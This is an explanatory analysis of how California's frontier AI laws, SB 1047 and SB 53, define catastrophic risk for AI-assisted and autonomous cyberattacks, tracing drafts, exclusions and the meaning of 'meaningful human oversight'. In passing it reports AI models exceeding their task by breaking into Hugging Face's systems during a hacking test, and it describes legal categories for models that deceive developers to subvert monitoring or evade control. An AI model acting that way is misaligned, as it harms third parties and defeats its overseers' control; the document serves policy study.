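# Autonomous AI attacks and AI help for human hackers in frontier AI laws

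## How the laws define catastrophe, and two ways AI can figure in a cyberattack

Frontier AI laws are statutes that place safety duties on the companies building the largest general-purpose AI models. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have enacted similar ones. These laws deal with catastrophes, meaning events that kill or injure dozens of people or more, or destroy property on the scale of a billion dollars. Each law therefore has to define what part an AI model must play for an event to count. In a cyberattack, a model can write a malicious program that a criminal then uses, or it can break into a computer network itself. California's 2024 bill, Senate Bill (SB) 1047, would have counted attacks on critical infrastructure that a model either carried out itself or gave precise instructions for. The state's 2025 law, SB 53, counts a cyberattack only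 when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 passed the legislature and would have been the country's first AI-safety law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes his reasons. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June 2025, and Wiener built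 parts of it into SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

### The parts of a definition

Most of the duties in SB 53 depend on the term "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, defines the term in three parts, and a risk must satisfy all of them.

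One part of the definition is the harm threshold, which requires that a single incident kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Property may be intangible, which presumably includes data, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. Legislators changed the threshold while they worked on the bill, and they could change it again without changing the rest of the definition. In an earlier analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave it as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion.

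SB 53 also requires that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations) "materially contribute" to the harm. SB 1047 had a comparable test, described in the bill digest on the legislation database LegiPlex as whether a model would "cause or materially enable" a "critical harm", that bill's term for a catastrophe. Under either phrase, a model can meet the test without being the only or main cause, but trivial involvement is not enough. SB 53 expressly excludes harm that arises from a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

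The remaining part is a list of things the model must do. In SB 53 the list has three entries:

- giving expert-level help to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (a CBRN weapon);
- engaging in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
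- evading the control of its developer or user.

Whether a cyberattack counts depends mostly on the list. If a gang has a model write its malware and then does $2 billion of damage with it, the damage clears the threshold, and the model has probably made a material contribution. The attack still falls outside the cyberattack entry if the gang directed it throughout. If the same gang used a model's expert advice to release a nerve agent and kill 60 people, the weapons entry would apply even if the gang closely supervised every step.

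Under SB 53, the damage must reach the harm threshold and come from an incident in which the model does one of the listed things. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a think tank explainer, presents these requirements as alternatives, so that a billion dollars in damage would seem to be enough by itself. The difference matters a lot for hacking, because the gang's malware would count on the explainer's reading.

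The definition has two further exceptions. The first is lawful activity of the federal government, which would include a lawful hacking operation by a US agency. The second is information from a model that people could get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model of any size, including frontier models). The second exception fits the working group's advice, which the Assembly committee quoted, to concentrate on "marginal risk," the danger a model adds beyond that already posed by older technologies such as search engines. The committee defended the whole list on this ground, arguing that each entry describes something that used to require expert knowledge.

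### From answering questions to acting unasked

Human uplift is help from a model that lets people do harm they could not otherwise do, or do it faster or on a larger scale. Suppose someone who cannot program asks a chatbot for ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sends the result to a hospital. The person picks the victim and launches the attack, and the model provides the programming skill the person lacks.

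Autonomous conduct is action a model takes with little or no human direction while it acts. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

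These are the ends of a scale. SB 53 defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". The Assembly committee's analysis covers most of the range, from a model that writes the code for a virus to one that finds weaknesses in software and operates "with minimal or no human prompting". It helps to distinguish five points on the scale.

| Point on the scale | What the person does | What the model does |
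|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Plans the attack and carries it out | Explains how a certain kind of break-in works |
| Writing tools | Chooses the target and runs the program | Writes the malicious program |
| Carrying out approved steps | Accepts or rejects each step | Proposes a step, waits for approval, then executes it |
| Running an operation from one order | Names the target and waits | Finds a way in, moves through the network and takes the data |
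| Acting with no order | Gives no order to attack, and may not know of one | Attacks in the course of some other task |

A case's place on this scale depends on how much people direct the model, not on what they intend. The committee borrowed a common classification from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That classification separates malicious use, in which someone sets out to do damage with a model, from malfunction, which includes a model operating outside anyone's control. This division differs from the one between uplift and autonomy. If a criminal gives a model one order and leaves it to do nearly everything by itself, the use is malicious but the attack is mostly autonomous.

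The legal wording is also harder to apply in the middle of the scale. At one end, someone who asks a few questions and then carries out the break-in is clearly in charge. At the other, a model that attacks a company nobody mentioned is clearly not following directions. In between, a person who approves each step may be reading carefully or may be clicking "yes" a hundred times an hour. A person who gives one order may check in occasionally and could perhaps stop the operation, but never does. Whether SB 53's oversight condition covers such cases depends on the word "meaningful", which the statute does not define.

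### What the definition controls

SB 53 requires companies to document, publish and report information, but it does not forbid them to release a dangerous model. The definition of catastrophic risk determines what most of these duties cover. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence. AI changes so fast that legislators who act early may entrench bad policy, while those who wait may leave the public exposed, and SB 53 is meant to get them better information in the meantime. If that is the law's purpose, leaving a kind of attack out of the definition works against it, because the state will learn less about that kind of attack.

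The heaviest duty applies to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The Assembly committee called this a "very light-touch approach" because the bill requires companies to explain their practices but sets no particular standard for them.

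Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part.

Companies never release some AI models to the public, and release others only after months of internal use. For these models, large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office of another reasonable schedule. The committee explained that the summaries are included because the most serious risks may appear well before release, when no transparency report exists yet.

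All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but this penalty applies only to large developers.

The law also bars developers from retaliating against whistleblowers. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose a reasonable belief that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's other rules. The whistleblower chapter repeats the definition of catastrophic risk with the same oversight condition, but applies it to foundation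 models of any size.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not require a company worried about criminals using its model as a hacking assistant to assess that danger or publish what it finds. The company may still do both, and the statute encourages disclosures that go beyond industry best practice.

### Which incidents a developer must report

The term "critical safety incident" has a definition of its own, with four categories:

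- **Compromised weights:** someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Realised catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

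Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. Compromised weights and loss of control both require a death or an injury, and a realised catastrophe, on the natural reading, requires harm above the full threshold. KQED reported that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, which is right about these three categories but overlooks deception. The limits were added late, and the Assembly committee listed the narrowing of certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. The whistleblower chapter is still slightly broader, because compromised weights also count there if they result in property damage.

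The harm conditions matter a great deal for cyberattacks, because hacking usually destroys or exposes data and seldom injures anyone. If a model, acting entirely by itself, destroyed $300 million worth of a company's records, the attack would meet the oversight condition because no human was involved. But the loss would be below $1 billion and nobody would be hurt, so the developer would have to report the attack only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes. Without such deception, the attack would go unreported even if California rewrote its list of model behaviours.

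The reporting system is running. The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers submit incident reports and internal-use summaries, and where members of the public can report incidents. The office must review what developers send and may review reports from the public. Developers' reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will have to rely on an anonymised annual summary. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' state listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

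California has recommended expanding incident reporting, setting baseline safety standards for all AI companies and giving itself the power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, according to the Governor's press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are proposals, and the four categories of 2025 remain the law.

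## SB 1047: a model that conducts an attack or gives precise instructions for one

Wiener's original bill, from February 2024, covered any help from a model if that help would make a very damaging cyberattack much easier. The version that passed in August, which Newsom vetoed, covered such an attack only if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it.

The definition mattered more in SB 1047 than it does in SB 53 because it helped decide which models a company could release. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the text both houses passed, barred developers from offering a model to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would "cause or materially enable" a critical harm. Developers also had to assess a model for that risk before release and take reasonable care to put safeguards in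 place, according to AGORA's copy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

### The early test: how much harder without the model?

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. That version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), relied on the term "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if people could use it to enable a listed harm that would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without a "covered model", which is roughly what SB 53 calls a frontier model. The listed cyber harm was at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones.

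This test covered any kind of help. Working attack code, a list of flaws in a power company's software or a convincing fake email could each have counted, as long as the attack would have been significantly more difficult without a covered model. The developer had to estimate how much harder the attack would be for the same people if they had search engines, textbooks and smaller models instead. Because the comparison was with having no covered model at all, a company could not excuse its own model on the ground that a competitor's frontier model was just as helpful.

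The comparison is easiest to make for novices, who could not attack a power grid at all without help. A state's hacking team might be able to do it without the model, but use the model to finish in weeks instead of months. The February text did not specify whether saving that much work was enough, but difficulty is a matter of degree, and a large saving in skilled labour fits "more difficult" reasonably well.

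Developers had to apply the test before training a model. A developer that could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, or anything close to one, could make a "positive safety determination" and avoid many of the bill's other duties. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to demonstrate it. From the beginning, the bill covered both human uplift and autonomous conduct. A developer without a determination could not begin training if there remained an unreasonable risk that "an individual, or the covered model itself" would use the hazardous capability to cause a critical harm.

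The first amendments kept the test. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which analyses the 20 March version, describes the test in the same terms, and the California Legislature's 8 April version repeats it word for word. A marked-up print from the California Legislature shows that later in April legislators replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption".

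### From a capability to a harm

By June the bill's central term was "critical harm". *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, describes the bill with the committee's proposed amendments, which also removed the exemption. The cyber entry in its summary covers attacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The entry does not mention precise instructions or include the earlier comparison with a world without covered models.

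The phrase "precise instructions" was added to the bill after that hearing and by 22 August, when the California Legislature printed a version with the same cyber clause as the one that passed. The word "conducting" may have been added later. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a sympathetic guide to a late version, mentions only a model that provides precise instructions. So does *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Both may describe an intermediate draft that lacked the word "conducting". If so, that draft's cyber entry would have covered a model that explained how to attack the power grid but not one that carried out the attack, which the bill's separate entry on autonomous crime would have had to cover.

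| Date in 2024 | The model's part in a cyberattack | The model's part in other crimes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February to 8 April | People can use it to enable an attack that would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model | It "autonomously engages in conduct" that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it |
| 18 June, with the committee's proposed amendments | It causes or enables the attack | It autonomously does what would be a serious or violent felony |
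| 22 August and the passed text | It is "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" the attack | It acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and does what would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence |

The change from "hazardous capability" to "critical harm" also changed what a developer had to predict. A developer might find a hazardous capability by studying the model in a laboratory, but the likelihood of a critical harm also depends on who gets hold of the model, what they try and whether the safeguards stop them.

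### What counts as conducting an attack

The bill as passed defines neither "conducting" nor "cyberattack". A court would have had to start from the ordinary meaning of the words and a general instruction, near the end of the bill, to construe it liberally in favour of its purposes.

In ordinary English, whoever performs the main steps of an attack conducts it, so a model that only gives advice does not conduct the attack, however good the advice is. The main steps include finding a way into a network, stealing passwords, moving from one machine to the next, and copying or destroying data. A model can do all of this when a developer or user connects it to tools that let it run commands.

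The cyber clause has no condition about human oversight. The drafters put one in the next entry, on other crimes, so they seem to have left it out here deliberately. On that reading, a model conducts an attack whether a person gives it a single order or approves every command before it runs. The clause also does not require the model to act alone, so a person and a model could conduct an attack together. It is less clear how much of the work the model must do. If the model runs one scan of the target's network and people do everything else, it would be hard to say that the model conducted the attack.

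### What counts as precise instructions

The phrase "precise instructions" in this clause covers help to human hackers, and the bill does not define it either. A numbered procedure for breaking into a particular water utility's control system, with the commands to type, would clearly qualify, while a general explanation of how such systems work clearly would not. Most of what hackers want from a model falls between these two examples.

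Exploit code, which uses a flaw in software to get into a system, is the hardest case. If it was written for a particular piece of critical infrastructure, it would probably have counted as precise instructions, since the bill was to be construed liberally. Code is a set of instructions to a computer, and it is usually more exact than any written procedure. It would also be odd for a bill about catastrophic misuse to cover instructions for making a digital weapon but not the weapon itself. A developer could still argue that instructions are something a person follows, and that a finished program is a tool.

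A list of weaknesses less clearly counts as "precise instructions", because it identifies where to attack but not how. It becomes precise instructions if the model adds the steps for exploiting each weakness. For a very skilled attacker, the list itself may be the most valuable part, since finding an unknown flaw can take longer than exploiting it. The phrase therefore covers the help novices need better than the help experts need.

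A phishing message, which tricks its recipient into giving up a password or opening a malicious file, is a component of an attack, not an instruction for conducting one. If the model also chose the recipients, sent the messages and used the stolen passwords, it would be conducting the attack, and it would not matter whether it had given instructions.

The instructions must also be for an attack "on critical infrastructure". Suppose a model writes general-purpose ransomware for a user who names no target, and the user later releases it inside a hospital network. Even if exploit code counts as precise instructions, it is debatable whether these were instructions for attacking critical infrastructure.

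The bill defines critical infrastructure as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have "a debilitating effect" on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. The definition lists no industries, and a private company's system can qualify if enough people depend on it. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, took the definition to include basically anything that is economically important or matters a lot for health and safety. That reading is too broad, since many economically important companies could be offline for a week without debilitating the state.

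### Causation and the exclusions

A model that gives precise instructions meets the definition only if it "caused or materially enabled" the harm. Supporters gave slightly different accounts of what this requires. Mowshowitz said the model must make a significant contribution that supplies the means and is "counterfactually important to the outcome". He thought courts would probably have read "enabled" alone in much the same way. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* suggests that judges deciding whether the developer's own activities caused or enabled a harm would often ask whether the attacker could have caused it anyway.

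The comparison from February returned in August in a different form. The test was now whether a particular model, and its developer's conduct, had made a real difference to a particular harm, rather than whether covered models as a group made an attack significantly easier. Unlike the February wording, this could have helped a developer whose rival offered an equally capable model, because the attacker might have used the rival's model instead.

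One of the passed bill's three exclusions covers harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that because of the words "ordinary person", the exclusion would not cover information accessible only to people with highly specialised skills. His example was an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers used to make a bioweapon. By the same logic, if a model combined scattered technical reports into a working attack on a dam's controls, the resulting harm would still fall within the definition, even though each report was public. The exclusion applies only to information a model outputs, so it would not have covered an attack that a model conducted itself, even by well-known methods.

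A second exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to cause or enable the harm. It applies if criminals use a model to translate the menus of a hacking program they already own, because the translation makes the program no more destructive. A model that chooses the program's targets and works out how to break into each one does contribute materially, so the resulting harm is not excluded.

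The third exclusion covers harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. Calvin gave the example of someone who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. If that person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer has not materially enabled the harm.

### Crimes with limited human oversight, and other grave harms

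The next entry in the definition covers mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model's own conduct, whatever the target. The model must act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct must result in death, serious injury, or damage to or loss of property. The conduct must also be something that, if a human did it, would be a Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or would be soliciting or aiding such a crime.

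This entry can cover attacks on targets other than critical infrastructure, which the cyber clause does not. Suppose a model broke into a clothing retailer's computers by itself and destroyed $600 million worth of records. The retailer would probably not be critical infrastructure, but the conduct could still qualify because California's Penal Code makes it a crime to knowingly destroy computer data without permission. The June draft would probably not have covered this attack, because it required a serious or violent felony, and California's lists of those consist mainly of crimes such as murder, robbery and arson.

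The word "limited" sets a looser standard than "autonomously" in the earlier drafts or "no meaningful" oversight in SB 53. A person who starts a model and checks on it twice a day exercises some oversight, though arguably a limited amount.

The reference to aiding a crime probably does not extend the bill's coverage of human uplift to every kind of target, even though a model that writes malware for a thief does what a human accomplice would do. The model must still act with limited oversight, and a thief who requests each piece of code is directing it closely. Aiding a crime also normally requires knowing about the crime and meaning to help, which is harder to prove for a model than for a human accomplice. And if ordinary chatbot answers qualified here, the limits in the cyber clause would have no effect.

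The final entry is a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. It could cover an attack that people carried out with a model's help on a target outside critical infrastructure, if the consequences endangered the public. It might also cover harm that is hard to value in money, such as the theft of military secrets. It is unlikely to cover a purely commercial loss, even a very large one. A court might also hesitate to apply it to an attack on critical infrastructure in which the model's help was imprecise, because the drafters addressed such attacks specifically and chose the word "precise".

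### What the passed wording left out

Useful but imprecise help mostly falls outside the definition. A model might fix errors in a gang's own malware, find the valuable documents among those stolen, or suggest which of several approaches is most likely to work. Each could make a big difference to a large attack, and the February test could have counted all of them. Under the passed text, the model's developer could argue that the model neither conducted the attack nor gave precise instructions for it.

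The cyber clause and the entry on other crimes also exclude attacks that people direct against ordinary companies, however precise the model's help. If a model wrote a complete plan for emptying a retailer's databases and people carried it out, the cyber clause would not have applied because a retailer isn't critical infrastructure, and the entry on other crimes would not have applied because people were in charge. Only the catch-all could have applied to the developer.

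### The debate in 2024

Supporters presented the cyber provision mainly as a protection against misuse. An August press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, listed AI "being used to conduct cyberattacks on critical infrastructure" among the dangers and mentioned "automated crime" separately. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) likewise described guardrails against misuse. The law firm Pillsbury summarised the clause as covering AI used to carry out an attack, without mentioning instructions. Hardly anyone discussed how much help a model could give before its instructions counted as precise.

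The argument over uplift was mostly about causation. One objection was that ordinary programming tools, such as Microsoft's code editor VSCode, help hackers too. Mowshowitz replied that the harm had to be something the hacker "could not have done anyway using other means". This test excludes the code editor, but it also excludes much of the help a model gives to capable attackers, who could often have managed without it given more time. Mowshowitz also described material enabling as a significant contribution. That test is less strict and fits the bill's words better, since a person can materially enable something without being necessary to it.

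Other critics worried about open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. They argued that if any such model can be retrained to do harm, the bill would in effect forbid releasing one. Mowshowitz answered that a developer would be responsible only if its own failure to take reasonable care had caused or materially enabled the catastrophe. He thought a company should not release a model if it could not prevent catastrophic misuse that would not otherwise have occurred. When people pointed out that users can always talk a model out of its safeguards, he replied that developers should test their models on the assumption that some users will succeed. When critics called the risks imaginary, he replied that the faulty CrowdStrike security update that crashed computers worldwide in July 2024 seemed to have cost more than $500 million.

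Sophisticated attackers got attention largely as potential thieves of AI models. The bill required developers to protect their models against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded adversaries such as state hacking teams. *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argued that no company can keep a patient adversary out and that the bill would punish AI companies for failing. A commenter replied that the bill asked only for appropriate protections, so a break-in would not itself be a violation. The author expected investigators to blame the company anyway. Neither of them discussed the help that the same adversaries might get from simply using a model.

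None of these supporters or critics explained why the drafters chose "precise instructions". Calvin's overview gives reasons for many of the August amendments, including those on causation and public information, but does not discuss the cyber clause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in June that Wiener would keep refining the bill's terminology, and the phrase appeared within about two months. The drafters may have been responding to the complaint about ordinary programming tools, because a clause covering anything that "enabled" an attack could have made companies nervous about offering everyday coding help. This is a guess based on the timing and the effect of the words.

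## SB 53: from assisting in a cyberattack to acting without human oversight

Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, initially covered a broader range of roles a model could play in a cyberattack than SB 1047 had, and it did not reuse the phrase "precise instructions". By July, its text expressly included a model that only assisted. The 5 September version, published a week before the Assembly voted, added the requirement that the model act without human oversight.

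### The drafts of 2025

SB 53 began as a small bill. The 27 March version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed for an April hearing, protected whistleblowers at AI companies and created a body to plan a public computing cluster. Employees could report a "critical risk", an early name for catastrophic risk, and one of the listed ways such a risk could arise was "a cyberattack", with no mention of the model. However, a general test required a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage or deployment of the model would result in mass casualties or over a billion dollars of damage. The test applied whether a person or the model ran the attack, though a chatbot that had only answered a few questions might not meet it.

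The March text treated CBRN weapons the same way. It named the creation and release of a weapon but did not specify the model's role. Human involvement mattered only in the entry on other crimes, which required the model to act "with limited human intervention" and do something that would violate the Penal Code if a person did it.

In July Wiener turned the bill into a transparency law for large developers. The 8 July text, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, defined a "dangerous capability" as a foundation model's capacity to do any of four things, one of which was to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". This did not depend on a lack of human oversight, and the assistance did not have to be precise or expert, although the model still had to contribute materially to the harm. Help with a CBRN weapon counted only if it was "expert-level". The July bill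 therefore set a lower bar for help with hacking than for help with weapons, the reverse of the enacted law.

On 16 July Wiener accepted committee amendments that lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 and rewrote the list of crimes, but they seem not to have changed the cyber entry. On 20 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee was still describing a bill about "dangerous capabilities". Neither its analysis nor the Assembly floor analysis of the 2 September text quotes the cyber entry, so these documents show only that the entry changed between mid-July and 5 September.

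The September text dropped "assist" and moved cyberattacks into the entry on crimes. It also replaced "limited human intervention" with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". SB 1047 had used the phrase "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but not in its clause on cyberattacks.

| Text of SB 53 | The model's part in a cyberattack | The model's part in a CBRN attack | The model's part in other crimes |
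|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Acts "with limited human intervention" |
| 8 July 2025 | Has the capacity to "conduct or assist in" one | Has the capacity to give "expert-level assistance" | Has the capacity to act "with limited human intervention" |
| 5 September 2025, later enacted | Carries it out with "no meaningful" human oversight, intervention or supervision | Gives "expert-level assistance" | The same condition as for cyberattacks |

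A less conspicuous edit also matters for hacking. The July text counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted text counts only harm from a single incident. Suppose a model breaks into thirty companies over two months and does $50 million of damage to each. Under the July text, the state could have added the losses together, for a total of $1.5 billion. Under the enacted text, a developer could argue that these were thirty incidents, none close to the threshold, so no catastrophe occurred even though the model acted by itself.

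### What opponents asked for

In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups objected to the word "assist". In a letter printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they complained that the bill treated as dangerous some capabilities that existing software already had, such as the ability to "assist in a cyberattack". They argued that people can misuse AI models of any size, just as they already use computers and the internet for ransomware attacks, and they wanted the bill to focus on risks specific to advanced AI. They suggested excluding several categories from the safety protocols, including blackmail, theft by deception, publicly available data, contributions that were not material, and "cyber threats".

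Another opponent, the trade association Chamber of Progress, criticized the whole definition as vague. It warned that companies might be investigated over what a model "might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". Its printed letter did not discuss cyberattacks.

The September text gave the Chamber of Commerce's coalition some of what it had asked for. The text excluded harm from publicly available information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It also merged "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk", after the coalition had complained about overlapping terms, and removed the "scheme, or course of conduct" wording that the coalition's letter had criticised. The coalition did not get its way on extortion, theft by false pretense or cyberattacks, which all remained on the list. For cyberattacks, however, the text included an oversight condition that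 the printed letter had not proposed.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Its list of more than a dozen changes included the "narrowing and refining" of various definitions but did not mention the word "assist" or the new oversight condition. The Assembly's final floor analysis repeated the list, and the Senate's floor analysis described the amendments only in general terms. By then the coalition's remaining complaints were about matters such as company size, trade secrets, whistleblowers and fines. Its September letter, as the committee printed it, did not comment on the cyber wording.

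For *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published that December, the San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had made the late changes. Wiener's communications director said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He added that the AI company Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had talked with the trade group TechNet. A few days after the vote, Wiener could not recall many of the details. When the paper asked his staff who had edited individual lines and why, they said they were "unable to answer these questions". The paper also requested legislative records. The Senate Rules Committee supplied letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing a legal exemption.

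Neither article specifically discusses the cyber entry. None of the analyses, printed letters or news reports explains why the legislature stopped counting assistance with cyberattacks.

The legislature's statements of concern don't fit the change very well either. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still warned that "malicious entities, including state-sponsored actors," could use frontier models to attack power grids and other infrastructure. A state's hacking team would be very unlikely to leave a model unsupervised. But the committee's staff had copied that passage from July almost word for word, so it is weak evidence of how they understood the new wording. The findings at the start of the enacted law, in AGORA's copy, carry more weight because the legislature adopted them. They list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the catastrophic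 risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", which makes it hard to argue that SB 53 concerns only models that malfunction. The findings are still compatible with the oversight condition, since a malicious user can let a model act without human oversight.

### Whose oversight counts?

The enacted condition refers to "human" oversight but does not specify whose. It could mean oversight by the developer's staff, the person using the model, or anyone at all.

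The wording favours a broad reading of "human" that includes the attacker. The next entry on the list covers a model that evades the control of "its frontier developer or user", so the drafters named particular people when they wanted to. They wrote only "human" in the cyber entry.

If the attacker's oversight counts as human oversight, an attacker can take an attack out of the definition by supervising the model more closely. Suppose two gangs use the same model to wreck the same payment network, and either attack would cause $1.5 billion in damage. One gang gives the model a single order and leaves it to run unsupervised. The other reads each command before the model runs it and corrects its mistakes. The first attack probably fits the cyber entry, but the second does not, even though the damage is the same and the second gang may well have got more help from the model.

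"Human" cannot mean just anyone, though. If the network's own security staff noticed the intrusion and shut down half the servers, that would be a meaningful intervention, but it would be absurd to treat the attack as supervised because of it. A court would presumably limit the phrase to people with some control over the model, who would still include the attacker.

It may also include the developer's employees. Suppose a company's misuse team spots the first gang's session and watches it for several hours, hoping to identify the culprits, before cutting it off. The company could then argue that the attack had human oversight all along. A competitor that never looked at its customers' sessions could not make that argument.

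The best argument for counting only the developer's oversight is that another part of the statute uses "oversight" to mean a safeguard on the model. It requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" when they use it internally. A criminal who steers a model towards richer victims is not providing such a safeguard. If a court adopted this meaning, both gangs' attacks would fit the definition as long as no employee of the developer was watching.

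The law's wording doesn't easily support that reading, although it would make more sense of the law as a safety measure. "Intervention" and "supervision" don't similarly suggest protection, since people supervise crimes as well as prevent them. The same condition applies to theft and extortion, where the human nearest to the conduct will usually want it to succeed. And since a company's staff seldom watch a customer's session as it happens, the condition would exclude very little under that reading. Legislators could have achieved that result more easily by writing "conducting a cyberattack" and leaving out the condition.

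### How much oversight is meaningful?

"No meaningful" human oversight is a stricter condition than "limited" oversight in the earlier drafts, but it still allows a court to disregard nominal human involvement. How much involvement a court may disregard depends on what a person must do for the oversight to count as meaningful.

The table shows how three possible tests apply to four attackers, each of whom chose the target. "Included" means the attack meets the oversight condition and can count under SB 53.

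| What makes oversight meaningful | Gives one order and leaves | Approves every step without reading | Watches closely but never steps in | Reads and decides on every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Following the attack and being able to stop it | Included | Unclear | Excluded | Excluded |
| Making real decisions along the way | Included | Included | Included | Excluded |

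Setting the goal is the least plausible test of human oversight. Oversight, intervention and supervision all happen while somebody or something else is acting, and an order comes before the action. If giving one order were enough, the entry would cover only attacks that nobody had ordered, and many of those would already fall under the entry on models that evade control. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained its concern by citing models that operate "with minimal or no human prompting", which suggests that a little prompting does not exclude an attack from the entry. This evidence is weak, because the committee had used the same sentence in July to explain the earlier wording.

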